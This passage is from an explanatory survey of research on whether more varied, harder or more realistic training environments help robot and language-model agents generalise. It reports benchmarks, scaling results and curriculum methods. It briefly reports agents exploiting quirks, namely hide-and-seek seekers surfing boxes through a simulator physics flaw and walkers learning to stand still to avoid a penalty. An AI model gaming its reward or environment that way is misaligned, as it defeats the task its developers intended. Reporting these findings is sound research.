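*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) separates variety in scenes from variety in objects. The study began with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model succeeded in about 30% of its attempts to pick up household objects in simulated homes. The simulator offers 18 kinds of object, each in about 55 scenes. A new scene mainly changes what the robot sees, while a new object usually changes how it has to grip.

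The researchers compared three ways of learning from practice. The simplest trains the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. The other two use a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. One leaves the policy frozen, has it generate 32 actions at a time and carries out the one the critic scores highest. The other trains the policy to produce actions that the critic scores highly.

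The main experiment increased the number of scenes and objects together, from one task to 144 (12 objects, each in 12 scenes). Practice on one task made the robot worse at picking up objects it hadn't trained on. With more tasks, the critic-based methods began to help with those objects too. At best, they raised the success rate by 58 percentage points in new scenes with familiar objects and by 39 points with new objects. Imitating successful attempts transferred much less well.

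However, some of the improvement may have come from extra practice. The robot made 200 attempts at each task, so it made 28,800 attempts in the largest run and only 200 in the smallest. Cobbe and colleagues had kept the amount of practice constant in CoinRun.

The more telling experiment varied scenes and objects separately. The researchers trained the robot on one object, a box, in up to 16 scenes, and then on up to eight objects in one scene each. When both sets had eight tasks, and therefore the same number of attempts, training on varied scenes worked better in new scenes, by 6.6 points, and training on varied objects worked better on new objects, by 9.4 points.

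The two kinds of variety weren't equally useful, though. When the critic was allowed to change the policy, training on more objects raised the robot above its starting level on both new objects and new scenes. Training on more scenes, even 16, barely raised it above that level on new objects. The method with the frozen policy did worse than the original model on new objects after training on one or four objects, and overtook it only at eight. The experiment doesn't show how the curve continues, because the simulator had only ten objects left for training after the researchers reserved eight for the test.

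Similarity between objects explains much of the transfer. The policy-changing method became much better at picking up forks and knives when the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grip. The frozen-policy method improved from 24% to 44% on wine bottles when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, with soap dispensers and salt shakers among the additions. On the same bottles, the policy-changing method reached only 12%, well below the model's starting level. Even with 144 training tasks, changing the policy made the model better at gripping some new objects but worse at gripping others.

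Korniak and colleagues repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that differ much more in their layouts, movements and goals. Training on as many as 64 of these tasks didn't improve performance on new ones. The frozen-policy method caused little forgetting, while the policy that imitated its own successes lost much of its ability on tasks outside the training set. Korniak and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scale they tested and don't rule out that variety could help with such loosely related tasks. All of these results come from simulation, and none shows whether a physical robot would benefit equally.

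### What does each further gain cost?

In a second game from the CoinRun study, agents needed more and more additional training worlds to keep improving at a similar rate. Cobbe and colleagues had agents find their way through random mazes of up to 25 by 25 cells while seeing only the area around them. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agents solved 68% of new ones. Each doubling of the training set added about 4 to 6 points, bringing the score to 98% with 64,000 mazes. The first doubling required 1,000 additional mazes, while the last required 32,000 for a similar gain.

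A harder version of CoinRun, with many coins scattered over platforms, gave a similar result. A nearly perfect agent scores about 20 points per level. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 2.2 on new ones, and the score rose to 5.7 with 400 training levels, 8.9 with 1,600 and 11.4 with 6,400. Each of these quadruplings added about three points, but the next three, up to 409,600 levels, added only about one point each. Limited practice may explain part of this slowdown, since training stopped after 2 billion time steps and an agent with unlimited levels needed about 6 billion to finish learning.

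Robots trained by imitation follow the same kind of curve when they learn to see from new angles. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) trained robot policies on human demonstrations and on pictures of motionless scenes with different angles, lighting and clutter. A policy learns from the pictures which changes in an image leave the situation the same. Yang, Finn and Sadigh call these scenes environments, but the robot never acts in them, so they add variety only to what it sees.

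The success rate under a changed camera angle rose from 0.27 with 100 scenes to 0.43 with 10,000. If the trend continued, another gain of 0.16 would take a million scenes. Adding more pictures of each situation also helped gradually. The success rate was 0.38 with five variations of each, 0.43 with ten and 0.48 with twenty, so each doubling added 0.05. Yang and colleagues describe the improvement for camera angles as log-linear, meaning that equal gains require multiplying the data by a constant factor. They suggest that camera angle may require more varied data than lighting or clutter.

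Changing the training method can help more than adding a lot of variety. Yang and colleagues also used demonstrations from DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. When they added these to ordinary imitation training, the robot succeeded under changed camera angles 20% of the time on one task and 30% on another. When they used the same recordings to teach the policy which differences to ignore, its success rates rose to 60% and 70%.

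*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) reports that a robot's ability to generalise follows roughly a power law in the number of environments and objects in its training data. These robots also learned by copying human demonstrations, so the result can't show how fast a robot would improve through its own trial and error, which is what training environments are for.

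In both games and robotics, variety helps mainly with the kinds of difference that the training includes, and each equal improvement takes several times as many levels, scenes or objects as the one before. An addition helps only if it resembles something the agent will later face, so the total number can be misleading. In the experiments by Korniak and colleagues, the robot's success with forks and knives stopped rising after 64 tasks. The researchers suspect this was because the four kinds of object they added after that weren't much like forks or knives.

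## Do more training environments make language-model agents better at unfamiliar tasks?

Since 2025, several groups have run experiments on language models much like Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiment. Most of the environments in these newer experiments consist of a database and a set of tools, which are functions the model can call to read or change the data. *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job-seeking service. Its database lists jobs, applications and interviews, and its tools search the jobs or submit an application. A second language model plays the user. The agent talks to this user, calls the tools, and earns a reward if the database ends up in the right state. Language models can write such environments from little more than the name of a service, so researchers can vary the number of environments far more easily than they can with robots.

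The tests usually involve services that the agent hasn't practised on. In τ²-Bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop, an airline or a phone company, and must follow a long written policy. VitaBench covers deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings, and its users can be vague. For example, a user who only says they are ill may expect the agent to suggest light food. BFCL checks whether a model calls the right tools with the right inputs.

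### Does variety help when the amount of training stays the same?

Tu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 domains, such as pet care, email management and wedding planning. Each version had 1,024 training tasks in total. If the researchers divided them evenly, each domain had 512 tasks in the 2-domain version and 64 in the 16-domain version. None of the training domains appeared in the tests, and the training tasks lacked the written policies that τ²-Bench uses.

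The model solved more test tasks with each increase in the number of training domains, on both τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and its scores hadn't fully levelled off at sixteen domains. A task counted as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. The total number of training tasks stayed the same, so having more of them can't explain the improvement.

The first few domains seem to have helped most. The original model succeeded in an average of 9.8% of its attempts on VitaBench. To check that the gains didn't depend on a lucky choice of domain, Tu and colleagues trained two versions on different sets of four domains, which reached 13.8% and 13.3%. They call the sets non-overlapping, though both include job seeking. Their main model, trained on all sixteen domains, reached 15.0%. On average, four domains added nearly 4 points and the other twelve only about 1.5, although the main model may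 have had a different number of tasks.

Tu and colleagues conclude that the diversity of environments matters more than the number of tasks. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that diversity matters, because they didn't vary the number of tasks.

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied both and found nearly the opposite. They built 94 imitation web applications on which agents could practise operating a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Reinforcement learning would have cost too much for this comparison, so they used distillation, in which a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned to imitate successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic.

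One copy of the Qwen model was trained to imitate 3,000 attempts from 10 environments, and another to imitate 3,000 attempts from 80. The second did modestly better on OSWorld-Verified, a test of work with ordinary desktop programs. A third copy, trained on 6,000 attempts from the same 80 environments, beat the second by a substantially larger margin than the second had beaten the first. Doubling the attempts helped more than using eight times as many environments. One possible reason is that 3,000 attempts spread over 80 environments leave only about 38 for each, which may be too few for the model to learn much from any of them.

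Wang and colleagues say that extra attempts alone can't replace extra environments, but to show this they would have needed to train a fourth copy on 6,000 attempts from 10 environments. It's also uncertain whether the result applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from its own mistakes as well as its successes.

A third experiment with a fixed total comes from programming. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four environments, each with a different task involving short programs. Suppose the program doubles a number. In "induction", the model sees a description and some examples, such as 7 becoming 14, and has to write the program. In "deduction", it sees the program and the input 7 and has to predict the output. In "abduction", it sees the program and the output 14 and has to find an input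 that produces it. In "fuzzing", it has to find an input that makes a program fail a test.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems from each of the four environments. On programming-contest problems, the second copy was slightly less likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. It also did significantly better on two mathematics tests, although neither copy had practised mathematics during this training.

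Sancaktar and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The copy trained on 20,000 problems from the four environments did better than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems, both in mathematics and in solving a contest problem at least once in ten attempts. When they raised the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 for Qwen3-8B, its scores still levelled off early.

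The gain in mathematics may come from one of the added environments rather than from their variety. Deduction problems, for instance, make a model work through a calculation step by step, which is also useful in mathematics. Training a copy on 20,000 deduction problems alone would show whether the mixture was necessary.

### What happens when the training set grows as well?

In many other studies, adding environments probably also meant adding tasks, so a better score could come from the extra practice as well as from the variety. The main robot experiment by Korniak and colleagues has the same problem. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra practice can have the larger effect.

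*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 50, 75 and 85 tool environments from areas such as finance, travel and office work. The models first learned to imitate successful conversations and then practised by reinforcement learning. Their scores on BFCL tasks that take several rounds of conversation rose with the number of environments. With all 85, the 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 16.8 to 28.4, the 4-billion model from 33.5 to 48.5 and the 8-billion model from 41.3 to 49.0. The smaller training sets were random samples of the environments, so they probably also contained fewer conversations.

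Going from 75 to 85 environments brought a smaller gain than going from 50 to 75. Xu and colleagues suggest that the later environments may have repeated the logic of earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had contributed equally.

*Agent-World* (2026) gives better evidence of shrinking gains because it covers a much wider range, from no training environments to 1,978. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. It rose sharply between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that, even though almost 1,500 more were added. About half of the total gain came from one web-search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%, so the average is a poor guide to how evenly the benefits spread.

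The number of environments also depends on how developers count them. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained in tens of thousands of environments. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, built these by combining different tools and data from just over 20 domains, and gave each environment one task. Tu and colleagues, several of whom work at Meituan, would count the domains, which would make LongCat's training only slightly more varied than their own set of sixteen, though it had many more tasks.

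Reinforcement learning raised LongCat's score from 10.0% to 29.3% on VitaBench and from 78.8% to 88.2% on τ²-Bench. The training deliberately included users who made unclear requests and tools that failed. A version trained without these difficulties did almost as well on the standard tests, but it scored 13.3% on a VitaBench variant with similar problems, compared with 20.5% for the full version. As in the robot experiments, practice with a particular kind of variation helped with that kind of variation.

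Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) claim in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* that the breadth of a model's skill with tools is closely tied to the diversity of its training environments. They sorted more than 30,000 tools into over 1,000 domains and trained models, called AgentScaler, to imitate successful conversations in those domains. The largest, based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, improved from 67.2 to 75.7 on the tool-use test ACEBench and from 26.3 to 55.3 on the phone-company part of τ²-Bench.

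These figures compare a model before and after training, so they can't show how much of the gain came from having 1,000 domains instead of 50. Some of the tests may also have been more familiar to the model than they look. Fang and colleagues noticed that the databases and code their system generated for the domains of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, closely matched the official ones. If those generated environments were used in training, the model had practised on near-copies of some of the test environments.

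The number of environments alone predicts little about performance when training sets come from different groups. Xu and colleagues compared their 4-billion-parameter model with two others built on the same base. Theirs, trained on 85 environments, scored 48.5 on the longer BFCL conversations. A model from *EnvScaler* (2026), with 191 environments and more than four times as many tasks, scored 45.0, and one from Agent World Model, with 526 environments, scored 40.8. At 8 billion parameters, the Agent World Model version averaged slightly lower across all the tests than the base model, 28.7 against 29.2. The three projects also differ in the quality of their environments and in their training methods, so this doesn't mean that extra environments do harm.

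The table shows which of the designs hold the total amount of training data fixed.

| Study and model | Environments | Training method | Test | Result | Total data fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 2, 4, 8 and 16 domains | Reinforcement | τ²-Bench, VitaBench | Scores rise at every step | **Yes**: 1,024 tasks |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10 and 80 | Distillation | OSWorld-Verified | Modest gain from environments, larger gain from doubling attempts | **Yes** for 10 against 80: 3,000 attempts |
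| Sancaktar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 1 and 4 | Reinforcement | Contest problems, mathematics | Better at mathematics, mixed on code | **Yes**: 20,000 problems |
| Sancaktar and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 synthetic, against real contest problems | Reinforcement | Contest problems, mathematics | Four environments better at mathematics and over ten attempts at code | No, but the better model had less: 20,000 against 25,000 |
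| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 50, 75 and 85 | Imitation, then reinforcement | BFCL, longer conversations | Gains of 11.6, 15.0 and 7.8 points with all 85 | No control reported |
| *Agent-World* | 0 to 1,978 | Training in synthetic environments | Four tool-use tests | 18.4% to 38.5% | No control reported |
| Meituan, LongCat 560B | Tens of thousands, in over 20 domains | Reinforcement | VitaBench, τ²-Bench | 10.0% to 29.3%, 78.8% to 88.2% | Compares only before and after |
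| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3 30B | Over 1,000 domains | Imitation | ACEBench | 67.2 to 75.7 | Compares only before and after |

### How far do the gains reach?

*Near transfer* is improvement on the same kind of work with new tools or content, such as handling airline bookings after practising with job applications. *Far transfer* is improvement on a different kind of work, such as mathematics after training on code, or scientific research after training on office tasks. The laboratories are counting on training to build general problem-solving skills, which requires far transfer.

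Zhang and colleagues write the aim of training in many environments as maximising

J = the average of V(E) over environments E drawn from p

where V(E) is the agent's expected reward in environment E, and p is the distribution from which the developers draw their environments. An agent that does well by this measure should also do well in a new environment drawn from p, provided it hasn't merely memorised the ones it practised in. That is near transfer. The formula gives no such assurance about environments that p would never produce, so far transfer depends on whether the skills that succeed under p are useful elsewhere too.

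There is good evidence that training improves agents on unfamiliar tasks similar to those they trained on, though the gains tend to shrink as the tasks become less similar. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning on desktop programs and imitation websites. The models gained 7.6 and 10.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, which tests similar kinds of desktop program, but only 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena, a set of websites left out of the training.

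Even transfer to similar tasks can fail because of a small difference in the rules. Tu and colleagues tested a model from another project, Simia, which had trained with users who always ended the conversation. On the shop tasks in τ²-Bench, it scored 52.9, compared with 38.4 for its base model. In VitaBench, the agent has to decide when to stop, and the Simia model repeated its replies endlessly. It scored 2.3 on the delivery tasks, compared with 18.3 for the base model. Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model improved on average after training, but its score on the phone-company tasks fell from 21.9 to 13.2.

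The five environments that Xi and colleagues used differ more from one another, since shopping online has little in common with crafting items in a game. They trained ten models, each in one environment. On average, the models gained 46 points in their training environment and 3.4 in the other four, so about 7% of the gain carried over. The effect of a given environment also varied with the model. Training in the grid world raised the smaller model's online shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4 but made the larger model much worse at shopping. Some of the positive transfer may come from simple habits that help in any environment, such as giving commands in a valid format.

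New tasks in a familiar environment were much easier than tasks in an unfamiliar one. After the larger model trained only on the easier shopping tasks, its success rate on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Xi and colleagues also found that agents trained in several environments, either together or one after another, performed well across them and forgot little. A developer can therefore make an agent broadly useful by training it on many kinds of work, even if little skill transfers between them.

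The best evidence for far transfer is Sancaktar and colleagues' finding that training on code made models better at mathematics. They repeated their training runs with different random starting points, and the gain appeared in two families of models. Other training on code had mixed results. When they added 20,000 synthetic coding problems to 25,000 real ones, Llama 3.1 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at mathematics, but Qwen3-8B stayed about the same or got slightly worse. Code and mathematics are also unusually similar for different subjects, since both require exact reasoning over many steps. It would be more surprising if practice with office software made a model better at scientific research, and none of the three experiments with a fixed total tested transfer between such different subjects.

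Chetan Rane, head of product for agents and reinforcement learning environments at Scale AI, also sees limits. "There's proof that some amount of generalization happens," he said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), "but there are fundamental limitations." Scale supplies training data to companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta, so Rane sees a lot of this work, but his company also has a commercial reason to believe that customers will keep needing new environments. He added that models from different laboratories were becoming less alike, as some focused on coding and others on business or consumer uses. If skills transferred freely, the choice of training environments would make less difference to what each model is good at.

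Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. A larger model may transfer more of what it learns to new tasks because it has more general knowledge for connecting them with old ones. *EnvScaler* offers some support for this, attributing small models' poorer generalisation to their weaker basic abilities and greater sensitivity to noisy rewards.

### Can scores on unfamiliar games settle the question?

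Leading models have improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed for unfamiliar environments. The test, a successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, puts an agent into small interactive games where it must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

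Practice in thousands of environments could explain a rise this large if it taught the models to explore and adapt. But the companies don't publish their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how many environments each model practised in or how closely those environments resembled the test. Once the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, a laboratory could have built thousands of similar games, in which case a high score would show near transfer at most. The models may also differ in size, pretraining data and how long they think before acting, any of which could have raised the score.

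On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context. The same model earned both scores, so the 37-point difference came from the harness rather than from training.

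## What do harder and more realistic environments add?

The language-model experiments described so far mostly varied how many environments a model practised in. Developers can also make each environment harder or more realistic. Extra difficulty helps only up to a point, because an agent that never succeeds has little to learn from.

### How hard should a task be?

Many training methods, like the one Golubev and colleagues used for bug repair, learn only from tasks on which the attempts get different scores. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, which the agent can learn from, is therefore

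1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 64 attempts per group and a success rate of 2%, about 73% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 6% are mixed, and the remaining 94% or so use computing power without improving the agent. Larger groups make hard tasks more useful. At a success rate of 2%, a group of ten attempts is mixed about 18% of the time, and a group of 128 about 92% of the time.

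Developers' own targets fit this arithmetic. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups that build environments for the research organisation Epoch AI. Several wanted a model to solve a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that a model never solves may be impossible, so one founder wanted a person to solve such tasks first without seeing the answer.

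One suggestion was to discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A likely reason is that the model has little left to gain from the task and would learn more from a harder one. The formula doesn't explain the limit, since 64 attempts at a 70% success rate will almost certainly include both successes and failures.

The formula also assumes that each attempt either passes or fails. If the grader gives partial credit, failed attempts can have different scores, and the agent can learn from the differences.

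During training, a task may start out too hard, become useful, and end up too easy. One interviewee recommended mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks at 0% become learnable later. Researchers have also tried to make the difficulty rise automatically as the agent improves.

### Opponents that improve with the agent

One way to make an environment harder is to have agents compete with copies of themselves, so that their opponents improve as they do. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, did this with hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). The agents played in a simulated physical world with boxes, ramps and randomly placed walls. At each step, the hiders earned a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. The seekers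 couldn't move for the first 40% of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing directly for doing so.

At first, the hiders just ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to jump into the shelter from a ramp. About 10 million games later, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

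The researchers had expected the progression to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

Each new strategy gave the other team a harder problem without anyone redesigning the environment. But Baker and colleagues call the range of possible strategies "inherently bounded" and doubt that the agents would go beyond these six stages in the same environment.

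The researchers also tested whether the agents' skills were useful outside hide-and-seek. They trained the agents further on five new tasks with the same controls and types of object, and compared them with two other groups. One group learned the tasks from scratch, and the other had first practised exploring, with rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, working out the order in which to lock several boxes, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the explorers at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. When they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as agents trained from scratch but took slightly longer to learn, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the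 agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the world, but that their skills were too closely tied to the game to reuse easily.

### Programs that design the obstacles

Competition requires a game with at least two sides. For a task such as walking, a program can make the obstacles harder instead. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground.

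POET starts with flat ground. When a walker can cross a course, POET creates variations of it and keeps those on which the walker scores between 50 and 300. A score of 230 counts as success, so this range excludes courses that seem too hard or too easy. POET trains a separate walker for each of up to 20 courses at a time. It also regularly tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

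The researchers then chose courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on them with the same learning algorithm. The best of five runs scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still.

A more conventional curriculum started with flat ground and gradually added obstacles until they matched the target. This often worked for the easiest group of POET's courses, but it too failed on the two harder groups. The researchers conclude that walkers sometimes need to learn a skill on a course that doesn't look like a step towards the target.

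The comparison favours POET because the researchers picked the targets from courses it had already solved. They also gave the conventional curriculum only as much computing as POET had used on the line of courses leading to each target, leaving out what POET used on its other branches. The experiment is good evidence that practice on other tasks can make a very hard task learnable, but weaker evidence that POET finds the right practice efficiently. Each walker also specialised in its own course, so success on hard courses doesn't imply general ability.

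Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted to train a single agent that could cope with new levels. In one of their examples, a program places the walls of a maze. Random placement rarely produces anything resembling a maze, while a program rewarded whenever the agent fails learns to make the level impossible by walling off the goal.

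Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the designer for the difference between the two:

regret = second agent's reward − main agent's reward

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1. An impossible maze gives the designer a score of 0 − 0 = 0, and a maze that both agents always solve gives it 1 − 1 = 0. If the second agent always succeeds and the main agent succeeds 20% of the time, the designer scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The designer therefore does best with levels that are solvable but difficult for the main agent. As the main agent improves, the designer has to find harder levels to keep scoring.

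Agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar test levels than agents trained on random or worst-case levels. But the method depends on the second agent. If a level is solvable but neither agent can solve it yet, the designer gets no reward for it, just as if it were impossible.

### Adjusting the difficulty for language models

Many problems for language models have a simple measure of difficulty, such as the length of a list to sort. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments that generate such problems, including Sudoku puzzles, multiplication and calculus. Each environment starts at its easiest level and adds a harder one when the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the highest level so far. It drops the easiest levels once the range becomes too wide.

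In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters practised either sorting or multiplication. When the problems came only from the two easiest levels, the model mastered them and stopped learning, because it no longer got mixed results on any problem. When they came from levels 0 to 100, it continued to get mixed results on some problems, but on far fewer than when the difficulty adapted to the model. The adaptive version also did better on problems from 50 environments it had never practised in. Each version practised in only one environment, so the improvement came from better-matched difficulty, not greater variety.

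The researchers tested the effect of variety separately. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments respectively, with otherwise identical settings. Each increase improved results in the 50 held-out environments. A single environment can generate an unlimited number of problems, so a shortage of problems doesn't explain why the models trained in fewer environments did worse.

The best difficulty level varied greatly between environments. After 400 training steps in 256 environments, the highest level reached in each environment ranged from 0 to 12. Models trained on a fixed range of 0 to 20 did worse than models trained with adaptive difficulty, even though the fixed range included every level adaptive training reached.

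In a larger test, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training problems. Training on all 400 environments, which took about 1,100 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips, raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the original problems instead added only 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. This shows that new environments can restart progress, but it doesn't separate the effect of adaptive difficulty from that of new kinds of problem.

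These problems need only a single answer, but for agents that take many steps, developers can also adjust how long each attempt may last. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an agent that used a search engine. With a limit of ten turns, the agent improved quickly at first, but then its performance collapsed. With a limit of five, training was stable but performance levelled off. Starting with a low limit and raising it in stages gave the best final result.

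The table gives the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after training with a gradually rising limit.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | Rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites (WebArena) | 9.76% | 22.00% | 26.00% |
| Search questions | 18.75% | 34.00% | 38.25% |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 42.00% | 89.00% | 91.00% |

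Reinforcement learning itself accounts for most of the improvement, and the rising limit adds two to four points. The four-point gain, on the website test, may be only two tasks, since the scores of both trained models are consistent with a test of 50 tasks. The tests also use the same kinds of environment as the training, so they don't show whether the rising limit helps with unfamiliar work.

*Sokoban*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to marked places, is a similar example. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), an agent trained on a 6-by-6 grid with one box did better on a 10-by-10 grid with two boxes than an agent trained directly on the larger puzzle. But the researchers credit the first agent's success to extra training it received in how the game's world behaves. Its skills did not carry over easily to a different game.

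### When difficulty and variety go together

The sorting and multiplication experiment is unusual because it changes difficulty while keeping the model in one environment. In other studies, the effects of difficulty and environment are hard to separate. In the hide-and-seek study, agents trained with less random starting layouts went through fewer stages and sometimes settled for simpler strategies, such as carrying boxes as shields. Varied layouts therefore helped produce the complex behaviour.

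POET combines difficulty and variety by design, because walkers solve the hardest courses partly with skills they learned on other courses. The conventional curriculum failed, which suggests that difficulty alone wasn't enough.

### Does realism help?

The strongest claims for realism come from the data company Surge AI. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a simulation of customer support at an online shop for computer parts. The simulation has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, including orders, warranties and rules about which parts fit together. It also imitates the conflicting dates and missing information found in real business data.

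Some tasks are difficult because of this realism. In one, the agent must find every November order for a product, but the search tool returns at most ten results at a time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received ten orders, the earliest from 18 November, and treated the list as complete.

The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and another language model checked how many of them an attempt met. An attempt that met eight out of ten criteria earned 0.8, so the model could learn even when no attempt was perfect. The final test counted a task as passed only if the model met every criterion. After one pass through the training tasks, the model's success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

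The model also improved outside the simulation. Its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on the shop tasks in τ²-Bench and from 91.0% to 95.5% on BFCL tasks that require several tool calls at once. The broadest test was Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks use 32 applications and include managing servers and grading students' assignments. The model's success rate on Toolathlon rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three of its attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

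These results are evidence that practice in one detailed environment can improve performance in quite different ones, but they don't show that realism caused the improvement. Mehta and colleagues trained only one model and didn't compare the simulation with a simpler version, though they propose that comparison for future work. The improvement could have come from the expert criteria, the difficulty of the tasks or more practice with tools. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells training environments.

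Automatically generated environments have produced gains of a similar size. Tu and colleagues reported such gains on VitaBench, and Meituan reported them on τ²-Bench. The models, tests and amounts of training differ too much for us to rank the two approaches. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model in a single realistic environment and another copy in many automatically generated ones, with the same number of attempts, and test both on unfamiliar work.

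Cheap environments still have to work properly. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many developers use AI to make website copies that are too buggy to be useful for training. A simple puzzle can avoid such bugs without being realistic, and it costs far less than a faithful copy of a complicated product.

Realism can also make learning slower. In the *AgentGym-RL* experiments, a model's score in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory with clear rules, rose from 1.5 to 50.5, while gains on websites and search questions were much smaller. *AgentGym-RL* suggests that agents find successful actions more easily when the effects of those actions are clear. The tests also differ in difficulty, so this explanation is uncertain.

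The most direct evidence against realism as the main factor comes from *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a 2026 paper from Meta. Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments at a time (an online shop, the puzzle game Sokoban, a simulated household and the simulated laboratory SciWorld) and tested it in the other three. Training on Sokoban led to better results in SciWorld than training in the household did, although the household is more realistic and its tasks resemble SciWorld's.

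Good results in unfamiliar environments were more closely associated with two other properties, the amount of information the agent had to process at each step and the amount of planning the tasks required. Sokoban scored highest on both. The household environment contained the least information, and training there gave the weakest results elsewhere. In the team's early experiments, training in one environment tended to make models worse in the others, so a good training environment often reduced this decline instead of adding new ability.

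These findings are compatible with the results from Corecraft, which is full of information and requires long plans. Realism may have helped there by providing both. If so, an invented world that has as much information and requires equally long plans might work just as well.

The Meta team tested the first property by adding small amounts of irrelevant information to what the agent saw, without changing the task. This consistently improved results in other environments, even though it made the training environments no more realistic. The team didn't run a similar experiment on planning, so the evidence on planning comes from comparing four environments that also differ in many other ways.

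## Does training in environments create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

A model's average test score can rise after training for two reasons. The model may become more reliable at something it could already do, such as solving a problem in four attempts out of five instead of one. Or it may gain a new ability and solve a problem it could never solve before.

Whether training in environments creates new abilities or brings out existing ones affects how far richer environments can raise machine intelligence. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do, pretraining sets the limit on its abilities, and richer environments only bring the model closer to that limit. If training in environments creates new abilities, richer environments could raise the limit.

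### Counting successes over many attempts

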